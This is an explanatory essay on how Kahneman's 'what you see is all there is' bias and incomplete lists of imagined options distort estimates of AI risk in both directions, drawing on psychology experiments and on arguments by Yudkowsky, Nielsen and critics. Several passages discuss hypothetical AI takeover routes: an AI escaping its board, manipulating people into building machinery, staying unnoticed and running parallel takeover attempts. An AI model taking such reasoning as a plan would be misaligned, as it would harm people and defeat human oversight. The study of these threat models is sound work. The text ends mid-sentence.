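# "What you see is all there is": how short lists of imagined options affect judgments of AI danger, and whether faster thinking would give superhuman plans

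## Judging from the information at hand

"What you see is all there is" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase for the common habit of forming an opinion from the information at hand, with little or no allowance for the information that is missing. Kahneman won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for his work with Amos Tversky on judgment and choice. He shortened the phrase to WYSIATI and made it one of the main ideas of his 2011 book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

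The habit of judging from the information at hand affects estimates of what a highly capable AI system could discover or do. People make these estimates from the possibilities they happen to have thought of, such as attacks the system might mount or obstacles that might stop it, and their lists are always incomplete. How far the missing entries distort the estimate, and in which direction, is largely a question of human psychology. Psychologists were running experiments on it well before the phrase "what you see is all there is" existed.

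### Two kinds of thinking

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman divides mental work into two kinds, using labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 is quick, automatic judgment that takes little effort and involves no sense of choosing, such as hearing hostility in a voice or knowing that 2 + 2 makes 4. System 2 is slow, effortful reasoning that needs attention, such as filling out a tax form or multiplying 17 by 24. Most people know at once that 123 is too small an answer to that multiplication and 12,609 too large, but to get to 408 they have to go through steps and hold the intermediate results in memory.

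According to Kahneman, most beliefs start as System 1 impressions, which System 2 usually accepts. In a puzzle he uses to illustrate this, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and people have to work out the ball's price. The answer that comes to mind immediately is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet he reports that more than half of the students who tried the puzzle at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the intuitive answer.

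WYSIATI also rests on Kahneman's claim that only ideas active in the mind take part in a quick judgment, so a fact that a person knows but does not recall has no more effect than one they never learned. According to Kahneman, the mind builds the most coherent story it can from the active ideas, and the person's confidence depends on how coherent that story is and very little on the amount or quality of the evidence. For example, he asks whether an imaginary woman called Mindik, who is "intelligent and strong", will be a good leader. Most readers think "yes" before they ask what else they would need to know about her, even though the next two adjectives could have been "corrupt" and "cruel".

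Thin evidence can therefore make people more confident. In his talk *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking*, Kahneman (2011) points out that a little evidence seldom contains much conflict, so it makes a good story. He had noticed this in his own grading. When he read each student's exam booklet straight through, his marks for the separate essays agreed and he felt sure of them. When he switched to grading everyone's first essay before anyone's second, the same student often got quite different marks on the two, and Kahneman became less confident in his marks. The earlier agreement had come largely from the first essay influencing how he judged the next.

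Kahneman sees the habit as useful as well as a source of error. It lets people act on partial information, and the story they put together is often close enough to the truth. Experts' quick judgments can also be very good. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) gives two conditions for trusting them: the environment must be regular enough to allow prediction, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn its regularities, with good feedback on mistakes. Guesses about AI systems that do not exist yet do not clearly meet either condition.

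### People who know they have half the evidence

The experiment that Kahneman cites as bearing directly on WYSIATI comes from *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996). Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave 137 students at San Jose State University short accounts of six legal disputes adapted from real cases. In one, a union representative was suing a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager had called the police on him for talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students read the background and both sides' arguments, and voted like jurors. The others read either the background alone or the background and one side's arguments. Everyone then guessed how many of 20 jurors, all of whom had read both sides, had found for the plaintiff. They also gave a range that they felt 90% sure contained the true number.

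The students who saw only one side's arguments knew this, and the instructions reminded them at every case that the jurors had seen more. The missing arguments were also easy to guess, since neither side's lawyers added any facts to the background material.

| What the students had read | Mean guess (votes for plaintiff, of 20) | Mean width of 90% range (votes) | Mean error (share of jury) |
|---|---|---|---|
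| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 0.21 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 0.22 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 0.18 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 0.18 |

The students' guesses moved toward whichever side they had read. Surprisingly, students who had read only one side also gave slightly narrower ranges, about 10.4 votes wide against 11.1 for those who had read both. They ought to have given wider ones, because they had to guess the other side's arguments as well as the jury's reaction. The difference is statistically reliable, but it is less than one vote in a range of about eleven. Kahneman's retelling leaves out the figures, so a reader could easily imagine a much bigger jump in confidence.

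The accuracy results are mixed. Students who had read only the plaintiff's side did worse than those who had read both, but students who had read only the defendant's side did just as well. The error figures imply that about 48% of jurors voted for the plaintiff, so reading only the defendant's side happened to push students' predictions in the right direction. People who neglect half the evidence can still be nearly right if they are lucky in which half they saw.

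Hearing only one side swayed guesses more when Brenner and colleagues replaced the written arguments with videos of two actors playing the lawyers, each speaking for nearly four minutes. Among 203 new students, the mean guess was 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 after the defendant's and 9.9 after both. The ranges again differed by less than a vote. In the written cases, hearing one side had swayed guesses most when both sides had strong and evenly matched arguments, which is when hearing the other side would have been most useful.

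In a last experiment, which tested a remedy, 149 Stanford students each read one side of two cases. Half of them made their predictions straight away. The other half first ticked a box to show whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Predictions made after reading the plaintiff's side and after reading the defendant's side differed by 7.1 votes without that question and by 2.7 with it. The students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so they had not been dismissing it, but apparently they had not thought much about it until asked.

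That is encouraging, but a lawsuit is an unusually easy case because everyone knows it has two sides and so knows what to ask about. With a list of things an AI system might try, nobody knows how many entries are missing.

### People who do not know

In ordinary life, people often don't know that they are missing information. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied this in *The illusion of information adequacy*, with 1,261 American participants recruited online. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses beforehand. Participants read about a school that was running out of water and could either merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Two other groups read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments, and were not told that there were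 others.

The half-informed groups rated their information just as adequate as the control group rated the full set. The estimated difference was 0.00 (95% interval −0.021 to 0.022), on a scale where the average rating was 0.69. They also felt just as competent to decide. But while 55% of the control group recommended the merger, the share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging and 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against.

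As in the juror study, the half-informed participants were more confident, averaging 0.71 against the control group's 0.65. The gap was modest and came from an exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. Some of the half-informed participants then read the other half, and their confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that these people would keep their first opinions. About two thirds did keep their original recommendation, but enough switched that the group's final recommendations were indistinguishable overall from the control group's.

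An obvious objection is that the result is trivial, because the participants had no way of knowing that half the arguments were missing and so naturally felt well informed. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a made-up school may not have seemed very important to anyone, but they reply that real life usually works the same way. The reply is partly fair. The study shows that feeling well informed is a poor sign of being well informed, but it is weaker evidence that people reason badly. The juror study is better evidence of that, because its subjects knew that information was missing and still allowed too little for it.

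*People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reported what its title states, and the result was one of only 14 out of 26 that were replicated in a 2024 project. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), participants matched symptoms to illnesses, and a brief "blip" of relevant knowledge made them substantially overconfident. When everyone had to go through all the information, participants with the blip were less accurate than both those with more knowledge and those with none. That gap disappeared in a second experiment, where participants could stop looking whenever they liked.

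### Whether the idea needs two systems

The two-system picture has drawn more criticism than the experiments. Kahneman never thought the systems were parts of the brain. He calls them "fictitious characters" in the book, and said in his talk that he was losing friends over the language.

Some critics object to the division into two types as well as the language used to describe it. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that the division depends on four features of a mental process going together: whether it is conscious, efficient, intended and controllable. If there were two types, a process that takes little effort should also tend to be unconscious, unintended and hard to stop. Melnikoff and Bargh say that nobody has shown that the features go together in this way. Driving on an empty road, one of Kahneman's own System 1 examples, takes an experienced driver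 almost no effort, yet the driver means to do it and can stop.

Defenders have answered that this criticism attacks a theory they do not hold. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, had already complained that critics treat all such theories as one. They prefer a narrower version, in which quick, autonomous processes supply a default answer that deliberate reasoning may override. Pennycook and colleagues replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that a theory of two types of thinking needs only one defining difference between them, and that the other features need not accompany it. Melnikoff and Bargh responded that if the defining difference does not go along with any other feature, it cannot be used to predict anything. They also quoted the defenders' own papers, which repeatedly describe the first type of thinking as fast, effortless and unconscious all at once.

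The critics seem to have the stronger case on the broad picture, if only because the other side declines to defend it. Sherman and Klein (2023) reasonably conclude that we should test case by case how far a process has the features of one system or the other.

People's neglect of missing information can be explained without two systems. Brenner and colleagues attributed their results to the coherence of the evidence and did not mention two systems. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had earlier suggested that people become overconfident because they rely on considerations that favor their chosen answer and give less weight to those against it. That account does not need two systems either. *Missing the dog that failed to bark* (Cherubini and colleagues, 2013) reports three studies in which people weighed hypotheses against clues. Participants relied too heavily on the clues that were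 present and neglected what they could have learned from the absent ones. Those who did this more tended to be more confident.

The juror experiments weaken the idea that effort cures the problem. The students read legal arguments, worked out a number and then set upper and lower limits around it. This was deliberate work, yet they still gave too little weight to the side they had not read.

### Two senses of "fast"

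The title of Kahneman's book makes it easy to confuse fast thinking with fast computing. He uses "fast" to describe automatic judgment, which relies on whatever comes to mind, whereas a fast computer gets through more steps per second.

System 2 thinking, the deliberate and effortful kind, can be done at speed. In Kahneman's Add-3 task, a person reads out four digits and then, keeping to the beat of a metronome, reports each digit raised by three. Judged by how much people's pupils widened, it was the most demanding task he ever measured. Nor does holding a view for a long time make it a considered one, since someone can hold on to a first impression for a month without examining it.

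Applied to AI, the confusion leads to two bad inferences. The first is that a fast machine must be careless, because Kahneman showed that fast thinking is careless. He showed nothing about machines or rates of work. The second, more tempting inference is that a machine that does a year of human thinking in a day must reach conclusions as careful as a person would reach in a year. Speeding up a poor method does not make it careful. If a program solves the bat-and-ball puzzle by subtracting the dollar from the total, running it a thousand times faster will only produce the wrong answer, ten cents, a thousand times sooner. An extra question about the side they had not seen helped the Stanford students, and reading the same one-sided brief faster presumably would not have.

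Thinking faster can still help a mind a great deal if it spends the time it saves looking for what it has missed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind like ours that runs much faster. Kahneman's book doesn't cover whether this extra searching would make such a mind a better planner than people.

### A bias with no fixed direction

The experiments do not support reading "what you see is all there is" as a warning that unseen things are bigger than people think. The plaintiff's arguments pushed guesses up and the defendant's pushed them down, and the two halves of the school story moved people by almost equal amounts in opposite directions.

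Kahneman first encountered the problem as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He and his colleagues watched candidates for officer training try to get themselves and a log over a wall, and predicted from such exercises how they would do as officers. They were as ready to declare that one man would never make it as that another would be a star. Reports from the officer school showed that the forecasts were barely better than guesses. Because they knew almost nothing about what would shape each man's later performance, they judged some candidates too harshly and others too kindly.

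The direction of the error depends on what people leave out. The psychologist Shane Frederick asked American students how many murders occur in Michigan in a year. Those who remembered that Detroit, a high-crime city, is in Michigan gave higher estimates. Most overlooked this source of danger, so the state seemed safer to them. It would have seemed more dangerous if they had overlooked a reason for safety instead.

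People can underestimate or overestimate AI danger by considering only the possibilities that come to mind. One person thinks of three ways an AI system might attack, sees how to block each of them and concludes that the risk is small. This person hasn't accounted for attacks they didn't think of, and experiments with fault trees, which are charts of the ways a machine can fail, suggest that people barely notice when such items are missing. Another person pictures a single attack in detail, thinks of only two things that might go wrong for the attacker, and concludes that the risk is large without accounting for obstacles they didn't think of.

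## The view that short lists make people underestimate AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people cannot judge how dangerous a very capable AI would be by checking the few attacks they can think of. He is a writer on AI risk and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made their wider case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The part of it that concerns short lists runs roughly as follows:

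1. People think of a few routes by which an AI could harm them, see how to block each one and conclude that they are safe.
2. But the real world contains far more routes than anyone can list, and an AI that searches better than people do will find some of the others.
3. Blocking the routes on the list therefore shows little about safety.

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* says we could foresee a hundred new kinds of attack by a superintelligent system (one that far surpasses people in every ability) "and still not have scratched the surface".

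Up to step 3, the argument supports a fairly modest conclusion, that people should stop drawing comfort from their lists. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, but that claim requires further premises.

### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, usually because it is smarter than we are. His article *Cognitive uncontainability*, on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves.

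What an agent can achieve also depends on the domain. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if its options are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and if the known rules do not let people easily prove that a given outcome is impossible. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because people can work through the whole game. Someone who knows the basic strategies will always draw against a perfect player. Chemistry has too many possible reactions for anyone to work through, but people can still rule out some outcomes. Yudkowsky accepts, for example, that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

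Yudkowsky thinks nearly all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all we know, because real things are connected to so many other things. This applies even to games played on an actual table. A chess player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or switch pieces while nobody is looking. He imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that tic-tac-toe is safe only while the machine can't affect anything beyond the board.

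Yudkowsky says we should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a program that only reports whether mathematical statements are provable. This is the chance that we cannot foresee the AI's options, which is different from the chance that it beats us.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky himself asked what we learn by calling an agent smarter if nobody can predict what it will do. His essay *Belief in Intelligence* imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only look for the best move on the board, and so will make the same guess for both. But believing that Kasparov is better still leads the weak player to expect him to win.

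Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. This sounds paradoxical, since the result of a game follows from its moves. They explain that the rules of chess determine where every sequence of moves leads, but no player can see all of those consequences. When a stronger player makes a move that looks strange to you, you have probably learned something about the position, and it is probably bad for you.

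The example does show that a person can correctly predict a result without knowing how it will come about. But people are confident in Stockfish because they have seen programs like it win repeatedly, and we have no such record for conflicts between AI systems and humanity. Chess also gives both sides equal pieces, while a real conflict might favor either side from the start. MIRI's staff quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the world "a larger chess board", and they argue that outmaneuvering a smarter opponent is much harder in real life because there are so many more options. But some of those extra options would be available to the humans. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws the more cautious lesson from chess programs that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

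### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky thinks that people not only list too few options but would also fail to understand some options if they saw them in advance. He imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand bringing in cool water from a nearby river and running it over some surfaces, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner unless somebody ran the machine or explained it. They wouldn't know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure, or that electricity can drive a compressor. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win by using options that we "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" if we glimpsed them in advance.

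This goes further than Kahneman's "what you see is all there is". In the juror experiment, students gave too little weight to arguments they had not read. The 11th-century householder, however, could have the right answer on the list and still reject it, so neither a longer list nor a reminder that the list was incomplete would help.

Yudkowsky supports the idea by arguing that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated those of the 20th, though both were the same species, and he sees no reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. He also points to poorly understood domains, and expects human psychology in particular to hold surprises because it is complicated and people keep finding unexpected ways to exploit it. He acknowledges that well-understood domains such as chemistry, and the lack of any sign of aliens, count against the idea. The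 lack of alien visitors is weak evidence against undiscovered physics that allows faster-than-light travel, since such travel would make their absence even harder to explain.

Yudkowsky chose the air conditioner analogy already knowing that air conditioners work, which weakens it. The same householder would have been right to reject a sketch of a perpetual-motion machine, perhaps for no better reason. People may fail to see why a plan would work because it relies on facts they don't know, or because it is a bad plan. The example shows that strange plans sometimes work, but not how often.

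The physicist David Wolpert has different reasons for thinking that some possibilities lie beyond human imagination. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he argues that because brains use a great deal of energy, evolution should have given us little more than the mental abilities that helped our ancestors survive. Those probably did not include the ability to understand physical reality fully. He also argues that the billions of other species that have lived on Earth all lacked this ability. According to a rule from the mathematician Laplace, after N cases in a row have gone one way, the chance that the next will do the same is (N + 1)/(N + 2). With N in the billions, the rule implies that we almost certainly lack the ability too.

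This second argument is crude, as Wolpert says, because people are hardly a random draw from the world's species. He notes that no other species has built anything like our science. The argument from energy is better. But even if both arguments succeed, they only make it likely that there are things we cannot conceive of, and it might still be that none of those things would help a machine defeat us.

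### Scenarios as lower bounds

A skeptic may reasonably ask for one plan that would work. Yudkowsky's usual answer, given in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is a scenario in which an AI gets people to unknowingly help it build microscopic machinery. He calls this a "lower-bound model" and doesn't expect events to follow it, because a smarter planner would presumably think of something better.

The reasoning is sound but limited. If a planner has every option that people have thought of, plus others, its best option must be at least as good as theirs. The magazine The Argument noted in its review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, that Yudkowsky and Soares take care to present the extinction story in their book as one possibility among many. MIRI's staff likewise offer a small nation of brilliant scientists, working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, as "a minimum floor" for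 a superintelligent AI's abilities.

But if the plan that people thought of would fail, we learn almost nothing from the lower bound that an AI can do at least as well. Yudkowsky says that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem, working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts those shapes. That is a fair point against people who treat a current obstacle as permanent. But his scenario has several other steps, and a vivid story can make each of them feel more likely than it is.

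Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, explains why scenarios of this kind so often leave people unconvinced. Michael Nielsen is a physicist who takes the risk seriously and doubts the arguments on both sides. He recalls an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathizes, but sees what he calls three persuasion paradoxes:

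- The best evidence for the danger would be a detailed, checkable recipe for extinction, and anyone who worked one out would be creating the danger.
- A truly convincing argument would probably lead people to act, and so might prevent the very thing it predicted.
- If we can describe a route to extinction in detail, then by definition it does not require superhuman intelligence.

The last of these applies to short lists because every example people offer comes from the part of the range they can imagine, so even a good set of examples may be a poor sample of what a better planner would consider. Nielsen uses the novelist Vernor Vinge's image of "an opaque wall across the future", but adds that the wall is not entirely opaque, since no AI will prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics.

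He also says that the paradoxes would hold even if the worry were "total baloney". They explain why strong evidence is lacking but can't replace it, and anyone who believes in a hidden danger could make the same excuse.

In a later talk, *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen attributes much of the disagreement among experts to how readily they accept simplified models and rules of thumb as evidence. He reminds skeptics of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy presumably judged it by the explosives he knew. Pessimists can make a similar mistake, because people's lists of defenses are short too. In his earlier essay, Nielsen warns that it is easy to confuse not knowing of a solution with there being none. He gives the example of the 1970s and 1980s, when many people expected population growth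 to end in calamity, before urbanization, birth control and better food production mostly removed the threat.

### Other biases in the same direction

The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects several further biases to make developers underrate AI risk. He described them in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt he cut from a 2018 draft because a prospective coauthor thought AI academics would know too little cognitive science. Many famous psychology results had failed to replicate by then, so he chose biases that had replicated well.

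One is the illusion of control, which leads people to overrate their chance of success. He cites a review of 53 experiments on it, and fears that developers might not notice that they had built something nobody could control. Another is escalation of commitment, which leads people to put more into a failing course of action. Software teams appear prone to it, so a team with a powerful but unsafe design might press on instead of starting again. The mere-exposure effect, which a review of 208 experiments found to be robust, makes people like things more the more often they encounter them, so developers who work with a system every day might come to feel it is safe. Optimism bias leads people to think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, get divorced or crash a car.

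Critch's remaining entry is scope insensitivity, which means that people's intuitive judgments hardly change with size, even when the differences are very large. He acknowledges that this could make people overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it.

None of these biases is the neglect of unlisted options, and Critch cites no experiment in which anyone judged the danger of an AI system, so his case is a plausible extrapolation. It is also mainly about developers, who have invested in their systems and see them every day, and it applies less well to outsiders. MIRI's staff have their own list of common errors: relying on familiar analogies, underestimating feedback loops and exponential growth, and overrating human intelligence compared with what is possible. All of these errors make AI look less dangerous. But both lists come from people who already thought others were underrating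 the danger, and someone who thought the opposite could draw up another. Critch mentions that overestimating risks would deprive the world of the technology's benefits. He left this aside because AI researchers were well funded and generally optimistic, so overestimation did not seem to be holding them back.

### From an unlisted route to a working one

Even if there are many routes nobody has listed, it does not follow that any of them works. The chance of success also depends on how likely each route is to work. If an AI tries *n* independent routes, each with probability *q* of working, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

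| Routes tried (*n*) | If each works 1 time in 1,000 | If each works 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Someone who thinks of three routes when there are a thousand has badly underestimated *n*. If each route's chance of working, *q*, is one in a thousand, they will put the danger at 0.3% when it is really 63%. If *q* is one in a million, they will still underestimate the danger more than 300-fold, but the true danger will be only 0.1%. The habit of judging from what is in view explains why people get *n* wrong, but it is not evidence about the size of *q*.

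An AI finding a surprising route doesn't show that it is more competent than people overall. Yudkowsky himself says that an AI could be less competent overall and still be unpredictable, because it was searching a part of a rich domain that people find hard to handle. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be seen this way.

The formula also assumes that the routes are independent, but real ones may share a step. If every route requires the AI to go unnoticed for several months, and it has a 10% chance of doing so, the total chance of success cannot exceed 10%, however many routes there are. MIRI's staff say that a superintelligent AI could attempt many takeover plans at once and would need only one to succeed. That is right if the attempts do not interfere with one another, but a clumsy attempt could alert people to all the others, so an AI might get to try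 far fewer routes than exist.

Yudkowsky has a good reply to the calculation, which is that a capable planner does not pick routes at random. *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when programmers forbid an AI's favorite option, it will often turn to the most similar option they forgot to forbid. If an AI is trying to make people happy and its programmers rule out giving them heroin, it is very likely to find another chemical or trick that does mostly the same thing. Yudkowsky notes that businesses often behave like this when a government outlaws a profitable practice. The problem does not arise in tic-tac-toe, because we can check every square and confirm that none is a near-substitute for the center.

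On this reply, what matters is the highest value of *q* rather than the average, provided the AI can tell which route is best. Suppose that 999 routes out of a thousand never work and the other works half the time. The average value of *q* is then 1 in 2,000, and an AI that chose a route at random would succeed about that often. An AI that could recognize the good route would succeed half the time.

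Nielsen makes a similar point with ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Some people argue that ice-nine must be impossible, because water molecules in the oceans have been jostling into new arrangements for so long that it would have formed by now. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring. The oceans' long history makes an accident unlikely, but even a moderately complicated arrangement would be extremely unlikely ever to have occurred by chance, and someone might still design it.

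So the skeptic cannot assume that *q* is small just because most plans fail. But the reply works only if a route with a high chance of success exists and the AI can recognize it without trying all the bad ones. Nielsen separates these questions when he discusses "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple ways to destroy the world. Whether such recipes exist depends on physics and technology, not on AI. He says it is "by no means obvious" that an AI could find them, since the gap between what people understand and a complete understanding of the universe is probably enormous. He says his intuition is to be extremely concerned on both counts.

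Yudkowsky's examples of near-substitutes also come from the cases where searching works best. A rule forbids the heroin, but no physical limit stops the AI from using a similar drug. When the obstacle is physical, similar options usually fail too. A chemist who cannot turn lead into gold with one acid will not do it with the next thousand. How much a better search would help an AI therefore depends on whether rules or physical limits block it, and people's short lists don't show which.

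MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively in the near term. That estimate also relies on claims beyond the one about short lists, especially that a superintelligent AI would gain a huge lead in technology, like a modern army's lead over one from the 11th century. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity is one of the questions they leave unsettled. Someone could accept everything they say about short lists and still arrive at a far lower number. Someone could also be alarmed without relying on unlisted routes. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes how a superintelligent AI might come up with plans that people could not imagine, but he argues that the danger does not depend on it.

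## The view that imagined scenarios inflate the danger

People who fear AI also judge from short lists. Someone who writes a story in which an AI takes over has to think of the steps that lead there, and usually puts much less effort into thinking of obstacles. The story is coherent, which Kahneman says makes people confident, and nobody notices the obstacles that the author left out. If so, "what you see is all there is" makes AI look more dangerous than it is.

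### Detail and probability

Adding a detail to a story can't raise the chance that the whole story is true. An AI takeover that starts with a stolen virus is one kind of AI takeover, so it can't be more probable than AI takeover in general. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked the students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

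Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. They changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked students which description they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% made the same mistake. Training helped more, though 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still got it wrong.

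The experiments on forecasts are closer to the AI case. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Most of the people at the congress were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
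|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |

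The forecasters thus gave the invasion and the diplomatic break together more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people who estimate probabilities mainly from scenarios can be badly misled. One reason is that scenarios make a plan's success through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. Takeover stories seem open to the same criticism, because a plan's success makes a plot, while the many dull ways it could fail don't seem worth writing about.

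However, the experiments don't show which of the two numbers is wrong. The students who gave the flood 2.2% may not have thought of earthquakes, in which case their figure was too low and 3.1% may have been about right. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this, saying that people overestimate events that are typical or easy to imagine, underestimate other events, or do both. So when a detailed story makes someone take AI takeover more seriously, it might be misleading them, or it might be describing a possibility they had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible, which is roughly what Yudkowsky says his own are for.

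People also make this error less often when they can picture countable cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When they asked about "100 men" instead of percentages, only 25% did. This remedy is hard to apply to AI takeover because there is no comparable set of cases to picture.

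### Talking about a hazard

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) warned in *Facts vs. Fears* that merely discussing an unlikely hazard may therefore make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows.

Their example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s, leaders of the field told the public about a remote risk of contamination from newly created organisms, and soon regretted it. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, people at first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then the debate became heated, and the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Many of those arguing forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and eventually vilified the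 scientists who had raised the alarm.

AI resembles this case in some ways, since some of the people who build it have warned about it and the most vivid versions of their warnings have spread most widely. But the example is an anecdote about publicity, and Slovic and colleagues do not report anyone's estimate of the risk before and after the debate.

They have better evidence from a study of causes of death. College students and members of the League of Women Voters judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. They also greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism. Two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Slovic and colleagues point out that the newspapers may have been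 following their readers' interests as well as shaping them.

The same chapter also cites evidence that availability can hide a danger. The geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on what they needed to worry about, and could not conceive of floods that had never happened. AI takeover has never happened either, but people have seen it in many films. Availability could therefore push their estimates up or down, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

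Critch lists biases that make developers underrate AI risk, but other biases could make people overrate it. People who talk about programs as if they had intentions may find it easier to imagine them plotting. People who work on preventing the end of the world may want their work to matter that much. And people who express every chance as a percentage may be reluctant to go far below 1%, even when the right number is tiny. These suspicions are plausible, as Critch's were, and have about as much direct evidence.

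### Six steps at 80 percent

Most AI doomsday scenarios rely on "compounding assumptions", according to *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its examples are that superintelligence is possible, that it escapes human control, that it is centralized, that it becomes an agent and that it decides to destroy humanity. A reader might think each assumption is likely and still have good reason to doubt that all of them are true.

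Suppose a takeover requires six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the story will probably not come true even though every step is likely. With twelve such steps, the chance is 7%. An author who explains more of the steps to make a story more convincing may not notice that the story is becoming less probable.

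Many takeover stories include a step known as the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems able to improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this depends on implausible assumptions about growth, and he discussed his doubts in a 2025 podcast interview with Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. If he is right, anyone who gave that step a probability of 80% should lower it a great deal.

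Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating usually goes wrong. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is an article by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Yudkowsky pointed out that Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%.

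In Yudkowsky's view, people who estimate in stages tend to make three mistakes:

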